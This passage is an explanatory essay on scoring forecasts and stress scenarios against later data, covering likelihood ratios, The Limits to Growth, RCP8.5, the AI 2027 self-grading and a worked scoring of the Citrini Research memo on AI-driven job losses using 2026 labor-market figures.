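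The scorer has to estimate how likely the actual result was under each scenario, which depends on how exactly each scenario's figures are meant. Suppose a scenario with a 5% chance of being correct puts unemployment at 6%, its rival puts it at 4.5%, and the actual rate is 5%. If results typically land within half a point of a correct path (a standard deviation of 0.5 on a bell curve), the actual rate is 0.22 times as likely under the scenario as under the rival, and the scenario's chance falls to 1.2%. If they typically land within a full point, the ratio is 0.69 and the chance falls only to 3.5%. A defender will want the wider spread after a miss and the narrower one after a hit, so the rules also have to set the spread in advance.

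A scenario gets credit for a correct prediction only against rivals under which the outcome was less likely. If every rival makes the same prediction, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the scenario gets no credit. For example, if more firms use AI in 2027 than in 2026, that fits the Citrini memo and Barr's gradual-adoption path equally well, so it favors neither. But it favors the memo over Barr's path in which AI stalls.

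Likelihood ratios from different claims can be multiplied only if the claims provide independent evidence. Benefit claims, job openings and unemployment tend to move together. Three ratios of 0.5 would cut a 5% chance to about 0.7%, but if all three figures reflect the same healthy job market, the chance should be closer to 2.6%.

### Grading only after disasters

People rarely check forecasts in quiet years. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers sought out the economists who had predicted it. Lerch and colleagues show why looking only at who predicted a crisis is a bad way to find good forecasters. They simulated 10,000 outcomes in which about a third of the variation was predictable, and compared three forecasters. The first knew the predictable part and reported it. The second always reported the long-run average. The third, the "extremist", also knew the predictable part but added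 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always reports the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Anyone who judges the three only on extreme outcomes will rank the extremist best, even though the extremist is by far the worst over the full record.

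Forecasters who know this have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters get credit if the disaster they predicted happens, while nobody checks the forecast if it doesn't. The threat of punishment also encourages exaggeration. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, although the country's supreme court cleared the scientists three years later.

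Cases should be selected by what forecasters said, not by what happened. A scorer can collect every published warning of an AI jobs crisis and follow each one until its forecast date has passed. The collection should also include mild scenarios, so that the scorer can check whether the warnings were more accurate.

### How a stress scenario can fail

A stress scenario isn't expected to happen, so it hasn't failed if it doesn't. One uneventful year is almost no evidence that the scenario was too harsh. If a scenario has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is a 36% chance that it won't happen in 20 years, and that chance falls below 5% only after 59 years.

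It can fail in other ways, and each leaves evidence:

- Its starting facts were wrong when the author published them.
- Its trigger occurs and the promised chain of events doesn't follow. If office employment fell by 5% and spending held up, the memo's loop would be in trouble even if nobody had ever expected a crash in 2028.
- The risk it was meant to test produces something much worse, as happened to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.
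- Its headline figure comes true but the losses don't, as with unemployment in April 2020.

Later data can't show whether a scenario was useful, but a record of the decisions it led to can.

### *The Limits to Growth* against fifty years of data

*The Limits to Growth* used a model to produce a dozen scenarios. In the "standard run", people carry on as they did from 1900 to 1970, resources become costly to extract, and the economy collapses in the 21st century. The book describes its graphs as predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word".

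*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner 2008) compared three scenarios from *The Limits to Growth* with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted best overall. Its industrial output per person was within 15% of the actual figure in 2000, and its food per person was within about 5%. Its population also fitted closely, but only because errors in the birth rate and the death rate canceled out, so a scorer who checked only total population would have missed both errors.

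Six years later, an update titled *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) again found a close match. It also highlighted that industrial output per person in the standard run starts a steep decline in about 2015. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that 2015 was less than four months away, and he reopened the discussion a year later (Quiggin, 2015, *Is global collapse imminent?*).

Turner acknowledged that the match didn't fully validate the model. The industrial data ended in 2007, eight years before the predicted downturn. A scenario in which growth continued might have fitted the data up to then about as well, so decades of agreement on output were very weak evidence that a collapse would follow.

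Herrington's comparison in 2020 used ten variables and four scenarios from a later version of the model. It measured both the level and the recent change:

value difference = (scenario − data) / data

change difference = (scenario's change − actual change) / actual change

A scenario passed on level if it was within 20% of the actual value and on change if it was within 50% of the actual change, with a further 20% limit on its typical error since 1990. On one measure of industrial output per person, the standard run passed on level because it was only 11% too low. But its change over five years was 107% below the actual change. A shortfall of more than 100% means the change was in the opposite direction, so output had started to fall in the scenario while it was still rising in the world.

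Herrington then counted how often each scenario was the closest fit, allowing ties. A scenario with very rapid technological progress was the closest fit seven times, one with twice the resources of the standard run six times, the standard run four times, and a scenario of deliberate restraint three times. Of the top two, the first leads to a moderate decline and the second to collapse. Herrington notes that the scenarios hardly diverge before 2020, so most of the likelihood ratios between them are close to 1.

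Nebel (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model to fit recent data better. The new version still projects a collapse, but most peaks are higher and come a few years later. Updating a model is good practice, but if its dates move after every miss, later data can never show that the scenario was wrong. A scorer should keep the original dates on record and grade the new version only on data that arrive after the revision.

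### The dispute over RCP8.5

Climate researchers published four standard pathways for greenhouse gases in 2011. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed no climate policy and a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) reports that actual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and have since been closer to RCP4.5, a middle pathway. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor were implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. They also found that many of the lowest pathways no longer matched events.

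Whether a scenario did well depends on which claim is being scored. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) describes how RCP8.5's designers chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy, and how many researchers then mislabeled it "business as usual". President Trump called it "wrong", as if it had been a forecast. RCP8.5 did badly as a description of where the world was heading, but it was mostly people other than its designers who made that claim. As a high-end case, it did what its designers intended, at least until it became out of date.

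*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that even the 90th percentile didn't imply a 10% chance of something worse, because nobody had designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely. Similarly, if two of ten published AI scenarios end in a crash, that reflects what their authors chose to write about and doesn't imply a 20% chance of a crash.

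Researchers also disagreed about which measure to use. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* reported that the pathway's cumulative emissions were within 1% of the historical total. This can be true even though yearly emissions slowed. Suppose a scenario has emissions of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 units over five years, and the actual figure is 12 every year. Both add up to 60, but in the last year actual emissions are 14% lower than in the scenario and are not growing. Total emissions are a sensible measure for studying warming, but anyone who wants to know where emissions are going needs the yearly figures.

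Scoring the whole set of scenarios is a fairer test. *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range* (Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2020) found that emissions had stayed near the middle of the projected ranges for three decades. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Duarte Santos and colleagues, 2021) found no systematic over- or underestimation of emissions.

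Events may have diverged from RCP8.5 partly because people heeded the warning. Chris Smith, one of the researchers behind the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". Nobody can measure this effect exactly, because nobody knows what emissions would have been otherwise. Hausfather and colleagues start from the average scenario without climate policy, which has about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and estimate that progress so far has removed about 0.7°C. Starting from RCP8.5 would raise that estimate to 1.7°C for the same events.

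Defenders of an AI warning could argue that it helped prevent the harm it described. If Congress passed generous support for displaced workers in 2027 and no crash followed, Citrini Research might say that its memo had helped prevent one. The scorer should then check the dates. A law passed in 2027 can't explain why the economy had already diverged from the memo's scenario in 2026. Warnings can also help cause what they describe, for example by frightening investors into selling.

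### How the AI Futures Project graded "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded its claims about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They compared the speed of actual progress with the speed in the scenario, so a score of 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Their overall score was about 0.65.

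| Claim | In the scenario | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | Right direction, about a fifth of the gain |
| OpenAI's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Four months late |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months | Too large |

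A scenario's total score depends on how its claims are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories and got between 0.58 and 0.66. Weighting each claim equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. These scores are higher because seven of the 15 claims concern computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider computing power less informative than what AI can do, which is a fair reason to average over categories. But the choice of weights determines whether the scenario looks well behind or only slightly behind, so a scorer should fix them in advance.

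Mistakes in the scenario itself affected two of the results. The first was an error in a published graph of the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published line and 1.04 times as fast as the intended one. Readers saw only the published line, so that is the one to score, with the correction reported beside it. The authors also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down had not yet come out. By late 2025, their estimate of the speedup had only reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start, so the error in the starting level showed up as slow progress.

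The misses are easier to judge alongside those of other forecasters. Respondents to a survey covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also overestimated progress on the coding test, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. But they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of the scenario's descriptive claims on pace, but these claims are weaker evidence. They acknowledge that one long passage was already true on publication. In another, developers would "frequently" update their models, which a reader objected could mean every day or every few months. Scores also depend on how partial hits are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count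 as half.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the multiplier to calculate new dates. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the leap it describes in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and staff slows as they expect. This is a useful way to revise a timetable, but it assumes that the same events will follow in the same order. An economy that had gone a third of the way along the Citrini memo's path by the scheduled date might be heading for a slower crash, or it might only have had a mild recession.

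### Clusters of forecasting questions

Scoring can begin before a scenario's main dates arrive. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose attaching a cluster of short-term forecasting questions to each scenario. Even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, let alone in 2050, but the answers to questions about next year can show which future is becoming more likely.

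Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI hurt workers?" would fail this test. The questions should also distinguish between the scenarios and cover different subjects, so that one misleading sign doesn't determine the result. For a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, Scoblic and Tetlock suggest asking whether China will control a particular island on a given date, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television will overtake Voice of America among African audiences.

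A cluster for the Citrini memo might look like this. The chances are invented, and the rival is Barr's path of gradual adoption.

| Question | Chance on the memo's path | Chance on the gradual path | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will new benefit claims average over 300,000 a week in June 2027? | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.53 |
| Will fewer than 20% of unemployed people find work in June 2027? | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |
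| Will New York or Iowa make insurers hold more capital against private credit in 2027? | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Will more US workplaces use AI in June 2027 than in December 2026? | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 0.4 |

A "yes" to the last question would be newsworthy but provide almost no evidence. The first two questions both concern the job market, so a scorer shouldn't multiply their ratios as if they were independent. The question about insurers adds more evidence because it tests a different part of the scenario.

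Forecasts on these questions are informative before anyone knows the answers. If the memo's path and the gradual path were the only two possibilities, and forecasters put the chance of a "yes" on the benefit claims question at 8%, the implied chance of the memo's path would be about 7%. If their forecast rose to 14%, the implied chance would rise to 20%. Scoblic and Tetlock see this as the main advantage over traditional lists of warning signs, which give no signal until something has happened.

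Other events, such as an ordinary recession, would also push benefit claims above 300,000. The cluster therefore needs a question whose answer would be different in an ordinary recession, such as whether employment will fall faster in office work than in construction and manufacturing, where job losses are usually worst in a downturn.

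## A worked scoring of one scenario against the data for 2026

In Citrini Research's scenario for late 2026, output is booming, pay is falling behind prices, and the market for office workers is collapsing. By early December, the data showed the first two but not the third. The memo's recession, crash and 10.2% unemployment are set in 2027 and 2028, so they cannot be scored yet.

### Job openings and layoffs

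In the memo, job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each one. The actual figure was 7.739 million, the highest since May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). About 7 million people were unemployed, or 0.9 per opening.

Trading Economics' *US Job Openings Rise Modestly in October* reports 6.882 million openings in February, the month the memo came out. Openings had to fall by 1.4 million to match the memo, but they rose by 0.9 million. A forecast of no change would have been much closer.

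Part of the miss comes from the memo's starting point. It calls 5.5 million a 15% fall over the year, but Fortune (2025) gave the October 2025 figure as 7.67 million, which would make the fall 28%. Citrini Research may have measured from the latest number it had. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) shows the openings rate hitting a low of 4% in December 2025, or roughly 6.6 million openings, and a 15% fall from there would give 5.6 million. The claim would still miss if it started from the October figure, because a 15% fall from 7.67 million is still only 6.5 million.

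Office work did better in October than in the memo's scenario. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Irwin notes that these fields look especially vulnerable to AI and have created few jobs in recent years. One month is weak evidence, though, and some of the 58% rise in finance openings, from 281,000 to 443,000, is probably noise.

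The first wave of AI layoffs, which the memo placed in early 2026, hasn't shown up in the national figures either. Employers laid off 1% of their workers in October, close to the lowest rate on record. The memo was right that hiring would be weak all year, but hiring was already weak when Citrini Research wrote it.

### The November jobs report

At first sight, the latest report looks more like the memo. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier estimates for September and October.

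Most of the losses were not in the sectors the memo predicted. Rainey reports that leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000. The survey's margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs either way, so a true gain of 90,000 could easily have produced this result. Before the report, ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) put average job growth for 2026 at 86,000 a month. The revisions and the November loss lower that to about 70,000, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025.

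Economists found the jobs report hard to reconcile with other data, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that employers had stopped adding jobs because almost everyone who wanted a job had one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and pointed to annual pay growth of 3%, the lowest in more than five years. Long's argument is stronger, because employers competing for scarce workers would normally raise pay faster.

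The labor force shrank by a million over the year, which could hide some displacement. If all of those people were looking for work, unemployment would be about 4.6% instead of 4.0%. That is still well below the 5.5% that the memo's October figures imply, and many of the million presumably retired or left the country.

### Pay, prices and interest rates

Citrini Research did better on real wages, meaning pay after inflation, which it expected to fall for most of 2026. Real hourly pay was 0.2% higher than a year earlier in March and 0.3% lower in April, according to Trading Economics. It was 0.7% lower in May, according to The Pine Tree's *Real Earnings Slip Backward As Inflation Wipes Out Effects of Wage Gains*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a rise of 0.1% for June (*Real average hourly earnings increased 0.1 percent*, 2026), a fall of 0.2% for July, and a fall of 0.7% for September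 (*Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*), which ties with May as the largest fall of these months.

October has no yearly figure, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect consumer prices during the government shutdown a year earlier. In November, pay grew 3% and inflation was about 3.7%, which implies that real pay fell again, by 0.7%. Real pay therefore fell in five of the seven months with data.

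Real pay fell mainly because of inflation, rather than the cause given in the memo. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, attributes part of the inflation to energy prices, which rose with the conflict in Iran. If prices had risen 2.5% in the year to November, the same pay increase would have been a real gain of half a percent. But slower pay growth contributed too. It fell from 3.5% to 3.1% in the year to the second quarter, enough to turn flat real pay into a 0.4% loss.

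Inflation also makes the memo's path for interest rates less likely. In the memo, the yield on ten-year government bonds begins falling from 4.3% to 3.2% in the autumn of 2026. But EconoTimes reports that consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. Without food and energy, the increase was 3.3%, up from 3.1% in September. According to Rugaber, many Fed officials favored raising interest rates again, possibly as early as the December 8–9 meeting.

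Long-term yields can fall while the Fed is raising short-term rates if investors expect a recession. But a drop of more than a point would be unusual while inflation is rising and the economy is growing quickly. AI has also been pushing prices up, whereas the memo warns of a deflationary spiral. Data centers have driven up demand for chips, electricity and copper, and in October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record. Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson argues that even if inflation fades, faster productivity growth could keep interest rates higher by making firms want to borrow and invest more.

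### The claims scored so far

In the memo's scenario, nominal GDP grows at a mid-to-high single-digit rate before the crisis. ABC News reports that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. If prices rose by 3% to 4%, nominal growth was between 7% and 8%. If employment grew by around 0.5% a year, output per worker rose by nearly 4%. That is very fast for one quarter, but output per hour also grew by more than 3% a year in 2009 and 2010, so this figure doesn't support the memo's claim of productivity growth unseen since the 1950s.

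The likelihood ratios in the table are judgments that compare the memo's path with Barr's path of gradual adoption. For example, job openings at or above February's level are judged to have a 10% chance on the memo's path and a 50% chance on Barr's, a ratio of 0.2.

| Claim | Due | Actual | Source | Verdict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job openings below 5.5 million | October | 7.74 million | EconoTimes | Wrong direction | 0.2 |
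| 1.7 unemployed people per opening | October | About 0.9 | Calculated from official data | Wrong direction | Same evidence as above |
| A first wave of AI layoffs | Early 2026 | Layoff rate of 1% in October, near a record low | Irwin | No wave | 0.25 |
| Office openings collapse | Late 2026 | Up 270,000 in two main office sectors in October | Irwin | Wrong direction so far | 0.5 |
| Weak hiring | All of 2026 | 3.4% of employment in October | Irwin | Correct, but already true | 1 |
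| Falling real wages | Most of 2026 | Down in 5 of 7 months with data | Bureau of Labor Statistics and others | Correct, partly for another reason | 1.6 |
| Nominal growth in mid-to-high single digits | By October | About 7% to 8% in the third quarter | Estimated from ABC News | Probably correct | 1 |
| Fastest productivity growth since the 1950s | By October | Output per worker up nearly 4% in the third quarter | Estimated from ABC News | Fast, but not that fast | 1 |

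Growth is weak evidence because productivity also rises on Barr's gradual path, and about half of the nominal growth was inflation. Real wages slightly favor the memo, since pay rises faster than prices on the gradual path, but the job market is strong evidence against the memo.

Openings, layoffs and office vacancies partly measure the same thing. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent gives 0.025, while treating them as a single piece of evidence gives 0.2. A value of 0.1 seems reasonable, and the wage result raises it to 0.16. Starting odds of 1 to 19 on the memo's path against the gradual one then become a probability of about 0.8% for the memo's path. Using 0.025 or 0.2 in place of 0.1, with the same wage adjustment, gives 0.2% or 1.7%.

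Citrini Research could reply that the scenario is right but is happening later than predicted. The 2026 data provide little evidence against that, because a version that starts in 2027 would look almost the same as gradual adoption until then. But that would be a different scenario, with 10.2% unemployment around 2029, and the original's wrong predictions should still count against it.

### Claims still without a verdict

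The scenario makes five other claims about what will happen by the end of 2026. The table does not score them, but it lists the source that would settle each one and roughly how informative the answer would be.

| Claim | Source | Ratio if true | Ratio if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 near 8,000 and Nasdaq above 30,000 by October | Closing index values | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Ten-year yield clearly falling from 4.3% by early December | US Treasury's daily yields | 3 | 0.5 |
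| ServiceNow's growth in new contracts drops to 14%, and it cuts 15% of its staff | Its third-quarter filing | 10 | 0.6 |
| The largest data-center owners spend at least $150 billion a quarter | Company filings | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Job postings drop sharply in software, finance and consulting | Indeed's data for November and December | 5 | 0.3 |

High share prices would fit any scenario in which investors like AI. The spending claim is weaker still, because in the week the memo appeared, Citadel Securities already put spending at $650 billion a year, or more than $150 billion a quarter.

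ServiceNow offers the sharpest test, but the company normally reports revenue and contracted revenue still to come rather than total growth in new contracts, so a scorer would have to pick a substitute measure. The staff cut is easier to check. If it happened, it would be strong evidence that a threatened software company had reacted as the memo describes, though not that the rest of the economy would follow.

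In the memo, the median American also uses 400,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that AI models process) a day by March 2027, ten times as many as at the end of 2026. That implies a median of 40,000 a day this December. But the median for any given day is zero if fewer than half of Americans use AI that day.

### Early signs of the causal links

Most of the memo's causal links remain untested because the job losses that should set them off haven't happened.

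Two small changes in the data fit the memo's scenario. In October, the number of people working part-time because they couldn't get full-time hours rose by 339,000 to 4.84 million, EconoTimes reports. Citrini Research's product manager who ends up driving for Uber might be in that group, and she would not count as unemployed. The share of workers quitting their jobs also slipped to 2.1%, which suggests that people are less sure of finding another job. In the memo, professionals cut their spending because of this kind of worry, but not until early 2027. Both changes also fit an ordinary economy with little hiring, and the part-time figure is a single month's change.

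So far AI has pushed prices up, whereas in the memo it pushes them down. That may change once the data centers are built and AI services get cheaper. For now, it means that a central bank facing a fall in demand would also be worried about inflation, which is close to the dilemma in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

Democrats won full control of Congress in November, largely because of voters' anger about the cost of living, according to ABC News. A Republican president will face a Democratic Congress in 2027 and 2028, as in 2008, when the two sides agreed to act. Divided government alone doesn't make the memo's two years of inaction likely.

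### What studies of AI and jobs have found

In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, drew on 18 months of the company's research to compare workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. Unemployment had not risen in the first group relative to the second. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude doesn't handle every task in any occupation on the Labor Department's list, and complex work still needs people to direct it and catch mistakes.

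The comparison is good because a recession or a rise in interest rates should affect both groups roughly equally. It also uses data on what people use AI for, rather than estimates of what AI could do. But the data come from one company's customers, and unemployment is a crude measure. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first office job isn't counted under any occupation.

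Payroll data can show changes that McCrory's measure misses. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation. The first version of their study, from August 2025, found that since late 2022 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. They compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year at one company could not explain the gap. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen.

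That result and McCrory's can both be right. Suppose 3 million people in their early twenties worked in these occupations. A 13% fall would be 390,000 jobs, or about 0.2% of the labor force. Many of the people affected would have found other work or stayed in college, so national unemployment would hardly move. The finding is also a relative decline, so part of it could come from growth in less exposed jobs rather than losses in exposed ones. And technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Comparing workers within firms may not fully remove that effect.

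A Danish study from 2025 found even smaller effects than McCrory did. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. By 2024, chatbots had changed pay and hours by no more than about 1% on average. However, most of these workers already had jobs, and Danish employers might adjust more slowly than American ones. The data also end well before the AI agents of 2026, so the study is weak evidence about their effects.

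Goldman's finding that job searches take five weeks longer in exposed occupations can be consistent with McCrory's. Longer searches would leave unemployment unchanged if the share of workers losing their jobs each month also fell by a quarter, from 0.96% to about 0.73%. That combination of fewer job losses and longer searches would be much like the "low hire, low fire" pattern Long describes in the whole economy.

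Together, these studies make a slowdown in hiring young office workers fairly plausible and a general wave of AI unemployment in 2026 very implausible. This pattern fits Barr's gradual path better than the memo's, although a hiring slowdown could be the start of a larger wave.

McCrory also made a forecast that can be scored. He said, "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", and added that he meant higher because of AI. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been less consistent. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that people whose jobs were 90% automated would become about ten times as productive at the remaining 10%. By June he was warning again that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. The deadline for his projected 10% to 20% unemployment isn't until mid-2030.

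### What would change the verdict in 2027

The most useful threshold for unemployment is 5.3% in June 2027. From there, unemployment would reach the memo's 10.2% by June 2028 if it rose 0.41 points a month, the fastest pace of the 2008–2009 financial crisis. From any lower rate, it would have to rise faster than that, on average, for a full year.

Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists July 2, 2027 as the release date for the June figures. The thresholds and ratios below are again judgments, and results between the two thresholds would change little.

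| Indicator | Supports the memo | Ratio | Counts against it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year yield, end of February | Below 3.5% | 12 | Above 4% | 0.3 |
| Growth in purchases on Mastercard's cards, first quarter | 3.5% or less | 5 | 5% or more | 0.4 |
| Job openings, April | Below 6.5 million | 7 | Above 7 million | 0.15 |
| Unemployment, June | 5.3% or more | 20 | Below 4.5% | 0.13 |
| Part-time workers who want full-time hours, June | Above 6 million | 10 | Below 5 million | 0.3 |
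| Real GDP, first and second quarters | Falls in both | 15 | Grows in either | 0.4 |

The yield comes first and could change the verdict before any layoffs appear. Mastercard's results, due in late April, test the memo's claims about shopping agents as well as consumer spending, but either the agents or weaker spending could cause a drop.

An ordinary recession, brought on by costly energy and rising interest rates, would also move most of these indicators toward the memo's figures. McCrory's comparison is the best available way to tell such a recession from a crisis caused by AI. If unemployment reached 5.3% and had risen about equally among exposed and unexposed workers, the memo would deserve little credit. If it had instead risen by two points among workers whose tasks AI can do and barely at all among nurses and electricians, the memo's account of the cause would look much stronger,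 even if its dates were off by a year.
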